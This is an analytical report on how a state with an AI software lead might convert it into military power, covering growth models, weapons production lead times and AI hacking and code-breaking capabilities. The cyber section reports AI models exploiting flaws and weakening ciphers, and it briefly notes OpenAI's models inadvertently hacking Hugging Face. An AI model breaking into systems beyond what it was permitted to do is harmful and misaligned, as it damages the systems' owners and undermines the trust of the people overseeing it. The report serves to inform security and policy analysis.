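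A would also have to choose between growing and arming. Binder's fastest growth rates require an economy to put nearly everything it makes into more machines, and interceptors don't produce anything, so arming early would slow A's growth. If A waited until its industry was enormous, it could arm very quickly, but until then it would have to defend itself with roughly the arsenal it started with.

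The table counts time from when A's weapons plants begin to double. Before that, robots must become good enough to run those plants, and the plants need machine tools and power. If weapons production grew as fast as electricity does in Binder's transition model, A would need more than six years to quadruple it. A's government could speed this up by giving weapons plants first claim on machinery and metal, the industries that Binder expects to grow fastest.

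### Outgrowing the world in peace

In its paper on outgrowing the world, Forethought considers a leader that never fights. Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes, but if robots let an economy turn more output into more labour, a larger economy may also grow faster. Suppose the leader produces 60% of the world's output, the rest of the world produces 40%, and the growth rate of each is proportional to its size. By the time the leader's output has grown tenfold, the rest of the world's has grown by a factor of 2.5, and the leader's share is 86%. When the leader's output has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98%.

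Trade weakens the argument, because if all the other countries trade with one another, they grow as a single bloc, and A must begin with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. By analogy with Britain's rise during the industrial revolution, Forethought thinks a lead in AI could plausibly raise that share to about 70%. It also notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half. No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade might temporarily reduce every country's output to a third of its previous level. Forethought thinks a leader might accept that, since an economy that doubles every year would soon recover. Its most serious doubt is whether the leader could stop other countries from copying its technology.

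The argument works only if nobody attacks A while it is pulling ahead. The excluded countries would see their share shrink every year, and A would be shrinking it on purpose by withholding trade and technology. Forethought suggests A could make its lead permanent by seizing the energy and materials of the solar system, but other governments could anticipate that too. Even A's partners might worry, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25.

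### Losing the software race but winning the factories

In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought's researchers ask whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance. One reason to think it could, given in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, is that such a state may be able to hold down consumption and put more of its output into growth.

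Binder considers two equal economies that can each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year when they reinvest everything. If A reinvests only half its output and B reinvests all of it, B will produce about twice as much as A after two years. If A starts two years before B, it will be 2.2 times B's size when B begins, but B will catch up within another two years. The advantage of reinvesting more would be smaller in the early years, because investing more than about 70% of output does not speed up the first doubling, Binder finds. Above that share, growth is limited by how fast the industries that make machines can expand.

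A country that already has large machine-making industries should get through that phase sooner. Binder found no reliable Chinese data, but he expects that an automated China would grow somewhat faster than the United States. China's manufacturing sector is also already about 1.65 times the size of America's, so if output doubled every year, the United States would need a head start of almost nine months to catch up. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese AI models lag American ones by seven months on average, although the lag in robots may be different.

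Guo and Xu (2026) argue in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* that weak demand, overcapacity and persistent deflation prevent China from leading that revolution. These are serious problems for firms that sell to consumers, but they would matter less in a military build-up, where the state is the customer and spare factories are useful.

A rival that is behind in software has less reason to attack if it expects to outproduce the leader. The motive for a preventive attack would be strongest for a rival that also expected to fall behind in production.

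### Whether early leads last

In the RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models whether a head start in AI fades or compounds, using 4,000 simulations of a leader and a follower over 20 years. The leader starts three to 24 months ahead in AI quality, AI adoption and hardware. Imitation then erodes this advantage, and the outcome depends on whether the leader's advantage in one area increases its lead in the others faster than imitation reduces it.

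The two economies converged in about a fifth of the simulations. In 39% to 62% of them, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's. In the rest, the leader stayed ahead by an average of only about 30%.

These shares depend heavily on the range of assumptions Sytsma chose to explore, so they are not probabilities. One assumption is whether a lead in AI widens itself, as it would if AI improved AI. Sytsma drew the strength of this effect at random from a range in which about five-eighths of the values are positive. Roughly 78% of the simulations with a positive value ended in a hundredfold gap. About one in 20 of the others did, mostly because the leader kept reinvesting its higher income in hardware. The study is therefore best read as showing how much the outcome depends on self-improving AI when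 the other assumptions vary widely.

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. A moderately strong package of restrictions on the leader's chips and supply chains prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 6% of the cases with it. The strongest package prevented the gap in about a quarter of the self-improving cases if the follower acted much earlier. Sytsma considers economic measures and takes no position on whether economic dominance would bring military dominance. But a government that accepted his results would have reason to act before it was sure of the danger. A lagging rival may not, however, control the supplies it would need to restrict.

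### The case for slow growth

Many economists expect growth to fall far short of an industrial explosion. Binder cites a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI will add about 1% to American output over a decade, but objects that it assumes AI stopped improving in 2023. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) attribute much past growth to fast-improving machines replacing people, but argue that "weak links" will slow any explosion even if AI keeps improving. A production process with many necessary steps can go no faster than its slowest step, so the tasks that remain hard to automate would limit the speed of the whole process.

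Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one. This is a good answer if most people can learn that task, but a poor one if production is limited by a specialised machine that only one firm can build, or by a power line that a court has blocked.

He also accepts that firms may take years to adopt AI, but calls a delay of a few years "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for long-run growth, but a few years could decide whether B fights A, because B would have longer to catch up or to prepare an attack while A's arsenal is still old.

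## Production records: how long chips, factories and weapons take to build

Growth models describe an economy that robots already run, but A would have to start with the factories, shipyards and order books it had when its software lead appeared. Companies and governments publish a good deal about how long chips, factories and weapons take to build, and past wars give some idea of how much faster production can grow when money hardly matters.

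### Robots and drones

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how many robots a year the world could be making three years after robots suddenly become able to do most manual work. They assume that this happens at the end of 2027 and creates almost unlimited demand.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Achievable yearly rate by the end of 2030 | Higher rate that still looks plausible |
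|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The drone figures include civilian models. The fast growth in humanoid robot production means little so far, because few can do useful work and most buyers want them for research or publicity.

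Humanoids need new factories, which take six to nine months to build at best in China, more often 10 to 12, and two years or more in most Western countries. The best case is based largely on Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In the United States, converting an existing car plant is quicker and takes six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build those plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, so labour is not the main difficulty.

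The tightest limit is a precision gear called a reducer, which turns a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year. The fairly simple humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation uses six, so current supply caps output at 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry gets any. Robots with dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers in total. Suppliers can expand, since reducers don't require clean rooms or nearly as much precision as chips, and Denain and Rivière think a tenfold to thirtyfold increase by 2030 is plausible if demand surges. Drones avoid most of these problems. Small workshops can assemble them, and the parts most likely to run short are propellers and possibly chips.

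Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots. Their figures are therefore a baseline that A would presumably beat. The margin depends on which delays come from a lack of know-how and which from a lack of machines, parts or power.

### What a surge in demand can speed up

Denain and Rivière also looked at six cases in which war suddenly raised demand for a complex product. American output of fighter aircraft was growing 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War, and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. Over three years, production would nearly double at the first rate and grow 22-fold at the second. Growth in American tank production rose from 2.57-fold to 4.47-fold a year, and in Soviet tank production from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold. American and European output of artillery shells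 was flat before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and then grew 1.7-fold a year.

Denain and Rivière conclude from the most comparable cases that a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Their figure for drones is only about 1.2, but it probably understates the speed-up in weapons production. Production of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, began in artisan workshops and grew to more than 2 million a year.

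Some of these rates are faster than the yearly doubling that Binder expects from a whole automated economy. A government at war can achieve them by moving plants and workers from other goods to weapons. A could do the same, so its weapons output might grow much faster than its economy, at least until it had converted every suitable plant.

A surge in demand brings money, extra shifts and converted factories, and lets a government put its own orders first. But it can't quickly create an industry that hardly exists. The United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing during the Second World War, even with enormous public investment.

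When demand jumps, the first effect can be a longer wait for delivery. This is happening now with gas turbines, which many new data centres need for electricity. Argus' *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (2026) reports that Siemens Energy received more orders in 18 months than in the previous two decades and is now filling orders for 2030 and 2031. An executive at a rival manufacturer said in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) that delivery times across the industry have stretched to five years.

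### Chips, data centres and power

TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors in April 2026 that a new chip plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, with "no shortcuts" (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). In July he said that it takes five to seven years to develop a new generation of chips, build the capacity and increase production (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Much of the work comes after the building is finished. TSMC had completed construction of its second Arizona plant by April 2026, but volume production will not begin there until the second half of 2027.

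TSMC has a strong incentive to build quickly because its customers want more advanced chips than it can make. Between the two calls, it raised its 2026 investment budget from at most $56 billion to at least $60 billion. While it waits for new plants, it is converting older tools to make newer chips and trying to increase the output of every existing line.

Chip plants take longer to build in the United States than in Taiwan. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, which builds chip plants, told Semiconductor Digest that an American plant takes 38 months from permits and design to first production, while a very large one in Taiwan took about 20. He put much of this down to experience, since Taiwanese crews already know what to do and can work from drawings with half the detail of Western ones. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives slow permits and the lack of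 round-the-clock construction as reasons for the American delay. Older data suggest a much smaller gap. For plants built between 1990 and 2020, the average time from groundbreaking to production was 736 days in the United States and 654 in Taiwan, according to Georgetown University research that TrendForce cites. Those figures exclude time spent on permits before groundbreaking, which may partly explain the smaller gap.

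Data centres go up faster. The largest take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to Epoch AI data in GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). After hearing that its first Colossus cluster would take two years to build, Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly built it in a record 122 days, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Colossus 2 reached 200 megawatts in six months, whereas other companies' large clusters took around 15 months, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*.

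Electricity supply is harder to speed up. Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power with the cores of old airliner engines mounted on trailers, but Tom's Hardware's *Turbine shortage threatens AI datacenters as wait times stretch into 2030* reports that these are running out too. Some suppliers of switchgear, the equipment that routes power and isolates faults, have already committed their output through 2028, according to The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*.

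A's compute could still grow during those years, because A would go on receiving the chips and turbines it had ordered before its lead appeared. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because companies ordered the equipment long ago.

### Missiles and warships

In 39 days of the 2026 air campaign against Iran, US forces fired more than 1,000 long-range Tomahawk cruise missiles. In *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Cancian and Park calculate that stocks will not return to their pre-war level until late 2030. Recent production has been below 200 a year. The Navy requested 785 more in its 2027 budget, and the first should arrive in March 2030.

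Cancian and Park divide the wait into three parts, using as an example the JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile already in production. About six months pass between the start of the budget year and a signed contract. The first missile arrives 36 months after that, and the last one 11 months later, for a total of almost four and a half years.

Interceptors, which shoot down incoming missiles, take about as long. Deliveries from the Army's 2027 orders should begin in May 2029 for Patriot interceptors and in mid-2029 for THAAD, which defends against ballistic missiles. The ship-launched SM-3 and SM-6 take 36 to 39 months from funding to first delivery. Small Wars Journal's *Part 3* (2026), drawing on an earlier CSIS report, puts the SM-3's delivery time at about five and a half years.

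Manufacturers could eventually make many more interceptors. Lockheed Martin builds about 650 of the latest Patriot interceptors a year and could make 2,000 with its existing tools and buildings if it hired workers and cleared bottlenecks among its suppliers. It needs new facilities to raise THAAD interceptor production from 96 a year to 400. Cancian and Park expect the industry's new capacity to come into use over five to seven years, and they say the problem is time rather than money.

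The JASSM also shows how much deliveries depend on earlier orders. US forces fired over 1,100 of them, yet Cancian and Park expect the stock to recover within about a year, because the Air Force has bought nearly 500 annually for a decade and many have yet to be delivered. A state that already had large orders in progress when it gained a software lead would expand its arsenal much sooner than one starting from nothing. The first weapons delivered would be old designs, but the state could load better software into some of them.

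Ships take the longest to build. American yards now need nine to ten years to build a destroyer or submarine, up from five to six in the 2000s, according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in *Challenges Facing the Navy's and Coast Guard's Shipbuilding Programs* (2026). A more recent CBO estimate for destroyers, reported in WorkBoat's *CBO assesses cost of Navy's new battleship program, shipbuilding plan*, is about 11 years.

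### Which delays better AI could remove

| Item | Usual time | Fastest known time | What sets the limit | Could better AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 33 months to double output | 10–16 months to double (estimate for a demand shock) | Propellers, possibly chips | Largely |
| Robot factory | 10–12 months in China, 2 years or more in the West | 6–9 months in China | Setting up the line, then reducers | In part |
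| Advanced chip plant | 3–5 years to build and ramp up; 5–7 with a new generation of chips | About 20 months to first production in Taiwan, plus ramp-up | Permits, installing and tuning tools | In part |
| Large AI data centre | 1–3.6 years | 122 days | Power supply | In part |
| New gas turbine | Up to 5 years | Sooner with converted jet engines, while they last | Manufacturers' capacity | Little at first |
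| Long-range missile, existing design | About 4 years | About 3 years from contract to first delivery | Parts, tooling, small past orders | In part |
| Interceptor, existing design | 3–5.5 years | About 2.5 years to first delivery | Parts, tooling, allies' orders | In part |
| Much larger missile output | 5–7 years | No faster modern case | New plants and suppliers | In part |
| US destroyer or submarine | 9–11 years | 5–6 years, in the 2000s | Shipyard capacity, skilled labour | In part |

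AI should help most with design, but design accounts for little of the time in the table. The Tomahawk and the Patriot are already designed, and new ones still take around three years or more. A's models could shorten the wait by designing weapons that use fewer scarce parts. Denain and Rivière mention a similar case in robotics, where the company Physical Intelligence uses better software to do high-precision tasks with simple grippers. A cheap missile designed around plentiful components might reach large numbers well before a better one that needed the same rocket motors as other weapons.

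Any new design then needs testing. For chips, engineers have to run wafers through the production tools and correct what goes wrong. TSMC's next generation of chips had reached yields close to 90% on a test memory circuit in internal trials by July 2026, but volume production is scheduled for 2028. Simulation can replace part of this testing. Blaschitz recommends "virtual commissioning", in which engineers test a digital copy of a chip plant to find obstacles before the plant is built. An AI that could simulate a plant or a missile accurately would reduce the number of physical trials needed, but probably not eliminate them.

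The gap between usual and best construction times is a rough guide to how much time AI could save. If American crews are slow because they lack experience, AI supervisors could supply much of what Taiwanese crews know, and the time to build a chip plant might fall by nearly half. A sufficiently frightened government could waive permits in a week, with or without AI, and skip most of the six months before a missile contract is signed.

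Shortages of materials and parts would probably last longest. Better planning can send scarce turbines or reducers where they matter most, but making more of them requires more factories, which need machine tools and parts of their own. The wait would shrink once robots could build these factories, but A would first need a large batch of robots. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* argues that manufacturing is not the real obstacle to automation, since production at scale takes only a few years once people know what to build. Those few years, however, would give B time to attack before A could turn its lead into military power.

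### How long the physical part of the lag would last

With today's methods, the physical part of the conversion lag lasts about one to 11 years, depending on the weapon. Drone output could double in roughly a year, and sooner if makers of civilian drones switched to military ones. Existing types of missile and interceptor take three to five and a half years, and greatly increasing their output takes five to seven. American submarines and destroyers take nine to 11.

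Nobody knows how much advanced AI would shorten these times. Suppose it cut them roughly in half, about what Taiwan's builders save on a chip plant. Drones would then take about six months, missiles and interceptors one and a half to three years, a much larger missile industry two and a half to three and a half years, and warships about five years. The warship figure isn't wildly optimistic, since it is close to what American yards managed in the 2000s without AI. Capable robots could cut the times further, but a blockade or a shortage of one vital part could cancel the saving. Training crews would take additional time.

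Because the weapons would arrive at different times, B's chances in a war would probably fall in stages. Drone swarms might weaken B within a year or two. Missile defence good enough to limit B's retaliation would come much later, if at all. In the bargaining examples, a peaceful deal was still possible when the decline was spread over seven years, but not when it dropped sharply in the first year. A sudden jump in drone numbers could therefore be more dangerous than the slow construction of a much stronger fleet.

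### What the difference between the United States and China does to each side's lag

If the United States holds the software lead, it will probably be slow to add ships and missiles but quick to add computing power. China's position is roughly the reverse. It launched ten nuclear-powered submarines between 2021 and 2025, overtaking the American rate, according to Breaking Defense's *China's nuclear submarine production rate surpasses that of US* (2026). In the previous five years it had launched three and the United States seven, EurAsian Times (2026) reports. The rise came after China added a second construction hall and other facilities between 2019 and 2022, so even China needed some years to build capacity before it could launch more submarines. China also builds robot factories in less than half the time most Western countries need.

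China's weakness is AI chips. Its leading maker, Huawei, would not reach half the output of the American company Nvidia even if it raised production a hundredfold by 2027, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory, a component AI chips depend on, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory should grow from almost threefold to ninefold over the same period. Multiplying the two 2028 figures puts Huawei's computing output at about 1% of Nvidia's that year. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

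China could therefore turn a good weapon design into hardware faster than the United States could, but it would have far less compute to produce such designs. The hope of outproducing the United States gives Beijing a reason to wait, but that hope weakens if the chip gap keeps Chinese models permanently behind. The historian Niall Ferguson (Ferguson 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*) thinks Beijing has rational grounds to feel insecure, because the United States is likely to reach AGI first.

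The United States is also short of missiles, for reasons unrelated to AI. Cancian and Park describe a "window of vulnerability" in the Western Pacific that will last until the United States has replaced what it fired at Iran. They think American combat experience may preserve deterrence in the meantime, while Ferguson believes the shortage is already weakening it. If a decisive software lead appeared before about 2030, the United States would have to protect it with a smaller arsenal than it had at the start of 2026.

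## Tests and incidents in cyberspace: what software can do without new hardware

Until its new weapons arrive, A has its old arsenal and whatever its models can do on existing machines, which could be considerable. A state that can enter enemy networks, read enemy messages or improve its old radars with a software update is stronger than its arsenal alone would make it, and it can act while its factories are still expanding.

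Six routes from a software lead to usable power need little new hardware.

| Route | What A might gain within months | What would still hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Access to B's networks and the ability to disrupt them | B's repairs, and systems with no outside connection |
| Code-breaking | B's messages, including some that A recorded years ago | B's switch to other ciphers |
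| Intelligence analysis | A reading of far more intercepts and images than human analysts can manage | The satellites and listening posts A already has |
| Planning | Better use of existing forces | The size of those forces, and commanders' trust |
| Influence | Persuasive messages to B's public in huge numbers | Censorship and disbelief |
| Software updates | Better sensing, aim or resistance to jamming from weapons in service | Old processors, testing, and equipment that nobody can update |

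The public evidence is strongest for hacking, very recent for code-breaking and thin for the rest. States analyse intelligence and plan wars in secret, but a 2015 breach described by Just Security shows where AI would help. Chinese intelligence spent months inside American government networks and took the security clearance files of millions of people. Human analysts would need years to read and cross-check that many files. A lead may matter least in influence campaigns. Fearon expects AI to let individuals and small groups carry out mass subversion, according to Perry World House, so B could probably run such campaigns with older models.

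### What the best hacking models have done

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, as CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* recounts. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but through Project Glasswing it gave selected organisations access and up to $100 million in credits to find and fix flaws in their own software.

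An attacker must find a flaw and then build an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on the model's ability to do both. For exploits, it combined about 15 tests into one index and put Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

The gain in finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But those organisations were spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited free software, had already checked their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch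 AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new one mainly raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

This difference matters for the balance between A and B. Attackers need an exploit to use a flaw, while defenders can repair the flaw once they know about it and need an exploit mostly to confirm that it is real. The clearest jump was therefore in writing exploits, the skill that attackers need most.

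The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take human experts an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. The model at first failed on a simulated industrial network, but the stronger version that went to Glasswing partners completed it in three of ten attempts.

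By 1 December 2026, two models had solved the hardest test the institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The testers had planted no flaw in it, so the models had to find one themselves. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, announced the result in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

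Models have also broken into real systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner. Just Security describes an earlier case in which Chinese actors used an American company's AI agent to carry out 80 to 90% of a hacking campaign. That case is hard to reconcile with any theory that assumes only the leader can use its lead, because the lagging side hacked with the leader's own product.

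AI has sped up ordinary attackers more than it has given them new abilities. The NCSC has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, many of them using cheap open models, but none exploited new weaknesses (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC's annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), likewise predicts that AI will change the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors much more than their goals. None of these tests or incidents pitted a model against an armed force that was expecting an attack, which is the case that matters most to A and B.

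### Code-breaking

Hackers usually exploit programming mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a weakness in the underlying mathematics of HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures (codes that prove who sent a message) and a candidate for a future American standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The AI model Mythos Preview needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find an attack that halves HAWK's effective key strength. The researcher who guided the model was not an expert in that branch of cryptography.

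The work needed to break HAWK's smallest keys fell from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of roughly 67 million. Larger keys remain out of practical reach, and HAWK was not yet in use. The model also sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the world's most common cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800, but the full cipher is unaffected. The price may matter more than either result, because at $100,000 per search, a government could run a thousand of them for $100 million. Checking the answers takes longer, and two researchers needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that the AES attack was correct.

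In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, meant to resist quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses. Britain's NCSC confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Its technology chief expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security" and out of criminals' reach (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

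A weakness of this kind would last longer than a programming mistake, which a company can fix with one update, because a mathematical weakness remains until every user has switched to another cipher. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. This year the US government moved the deadline for its own agencies from 2035 to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, although about 70% of British internet traffic already has the newer protection. If A could break a widely used cipher, it might therefore read some of B's traffic for years.

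Changing ciphers also does not protect messages that an opponent has already recorded. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are now collecting encrypted communications (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). American agencies could presumably do the same. Old messages can reveal agents, plans and commanders' habits long after the sender has moved to a safer system.

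How much this would help the United States against China is uncertain. China has its own national ciphers, which may or may not share the weaknesses, and there is no public evidence that anyone has used the discovery to read a rival's messages. But Beijing cannot be sure that nobody has, because it learned in December that American laboratories had found the weaknesses some time earlier and that the American government had known before everyone else.

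The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought in July that AI had become good at this work at almost the best possible time, because the world was already replacing its old public-key ciphers. But he said this held only if AI did not also undermine the replacements. Otto reports that Anthropic has since weakened the mathematics behind two of the new standards, though not enough to break them in practice, and is "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. States that adopt the new ciphers may therefore have to replace them too.

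### New code for old weapons

Software updates might do more for A on a battlefield than hacking, because they would improve weapons that A already has in large numbers. A better program could help an old radar pick out a small drone or help a missile ignore a decoy. Such updates can be written quickly, but they also have to reach the weapons in time. During the 1991 Gulf War, a timing error in the software of an American Patriot battery let through an Iraqi missile that killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Engineers had already written the correction, but it didn't arrive until the next day.

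But correcting a weapon's software is easier than giving it a new ability. An old weapon may lack the processor or memory to run a modern model, and its sensors limit what any program can learn about the target. Some equipment cannot be updated at all. In December 2026 the NSA told the owners of American national security systems to list the equipment they cannot patch and decide what to do about it first. It also warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. These warnings are about encryption, but a radio that cannot be updated with a new cipher is unlikely to be able to run a new AI model.

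The updates would therefore help A's newest weapons most, and the first large gains would probably come from computers on the ground, such as those that combine radar tracks or assign targets to interceptors. These gains would make A's existing weapons more effective but wouldn't give it more of them. If better software lets A use two interceptors per incoming missile instead of three, its stock will stop 50% more missiles, but a rival that can outbuild A may still exhaust that stock.

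### Why an advantage in hacking wears out

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argues that the first state to master AI hacking gains an advantage that is "significant but perishable". In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview from July 2025, he says the leader can repair its own systems before others attack them, or gain hidden access to an opponent's systems and deter the opponent by threatening to use it. He expects AI to bring a new kind of armament that keeps evolving, and he expects neither side to win a final victory.

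The advantage fades partly because defenders repair flaws. Suppose A holds a secret stock of ways into B's networks, and B's repairs and replacements remove a tenth of those remaining each month. After a year 28% would be left, and after three years 2%. Three years is about the soonest that newly ordered missiles of an existing type arrive. A would also lose many by using them, because an attack shows B where to look.

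Defenders can use the same tools to speed up repairs. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that took part in Glasswing, reported doing a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. But much of the world runs the same browsers and operating systems, so when A repairs a flaw for its own companies, it can no longer use that flaw against B. If A instead keeps the flaw secret, its own companies stay exposed to anyone else who finds it.

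Rivals also catch up quickly. No model could complete the AI Security Institute's expert tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. In RAND's 2025 trial, AI gave people no statistically significant help with hacking tasks, but *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that novices could do such tasks with AI agents by April 2026. Less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Both companies are American, but the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind an American model in hacking.

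A's perishable advantage could still last if A can keep renewing it. A model that improves every few months may find new flaws as fast as B repairs the old ones. How long this continues depends largely on whether flaws run out. The curl result suggests that they can in a small program that many tools have already searched. But Mythos Preview found subtle flaws that had survived for years in well-tested software, and programmers write new code every day. National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects AI to favour attackers in the near term. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) covers a letter in which more than 100 companies warned that organisations have only months to prepare. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* also urges software users to strengthen their defences within a few months. If these estimates are right, A's best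 time to attack through software comes early in the conversion lag, well before its new weapons arrive.

### Whether one cyberattack could decide a war

The Patriot correction and the Glasswing repairs would help A only at the margin. Jim Mitre of RAND raised the possibility of a much larger advantage when he testified to the US Senate (Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million of the best programmers. Such a model might produce a "wonder weapon" that could exploit flaws in an enemy's defences well enough to allow a "splendid first cyber strike". According to the longer wording in The Washington Times (2025), that strike would completely disable the enemy's ability to strike back through cyberspace.

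B would lose only its hackers' tools and would keep its submarines, aircraft and missiles, unless A could reach those too. Mitre presented the wonder weapon as one of five problems to prepare for, not as a prediction.

Cyberattacks have so far had limited effects on wars. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives three reasons: attackers could not confidently predict their operations' effects, they worked under cumbersome secrecy rules, and they had too few experts to run sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He expects AI to ease mainly the shortage of experts, and thinks this will be enough to make cyberattacks much more useful strategically.

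The remaining difficulty is predicting effects, and Fearon's argument about a disarming strike on nuclear forces applies here. He points out that such an operation would be extremely complex and that nobody could test it in the real world beforehand. The defender can also use decoys, vary its routines at random and keep vital systems off any network. If an attack must disable 50 separate systems and has a 98% chance against each, it has only about a 36% chance of disabling them all, assuming the systems fail independently. If all 50 ran the same software, the attacker could disable them all through one flaw, but would lose that chance if the defender fixed it. A might reduce the uncertainty by using its models to build replicas of B's networks from stolen documents and rehearsing on them, though it still wouldn't know what the replicas left out.

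The war in Ukraine supports the doubters. Russia had hacked Ukrainian networks for years before its full-scale invasion in February 2022. About an hour before its troops crossed the border, it disabled many modems on the Viasat satellite network. Ukrainian forces also relied on the network, but they found other ways to communicate and kept fighting. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, cites an article from the summer of 2022, *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly*, in which Kostyuk and Gartzke asked why cyberattacks had so far played such a small part in the war.

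But Russia used human teams and had no lead in AI, so the case cannot show what a million tireless AI programmers would do. It is better evidence of how defenders respond. An army that loses one network will try to use another, and foreign companies may help it. To decide a war, A would have to disable B's forces faster than B could improvise, and A's troops would have to exploit the confusion while it lasted. A might be unable to do that if its new forces were still years away.

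### How usable software power changes the rival's choice

Even a modest gain in A's abilities could make an attack on A less attractive. In the earlier bargaining example, where B has an even chance of winning today, B benefits from attacking whenever four years or fewer remain. Suppose that hacking, code-breaking and better software have already cut B's chance to 40%. B then benefits from attacking only in the last three years. At 30% it benefits only in the last two, and at 20% it never does. To close the window, A would need only enough ability to spoil B's plans, and reading B's messages might provide much of that ability by giving A warning.

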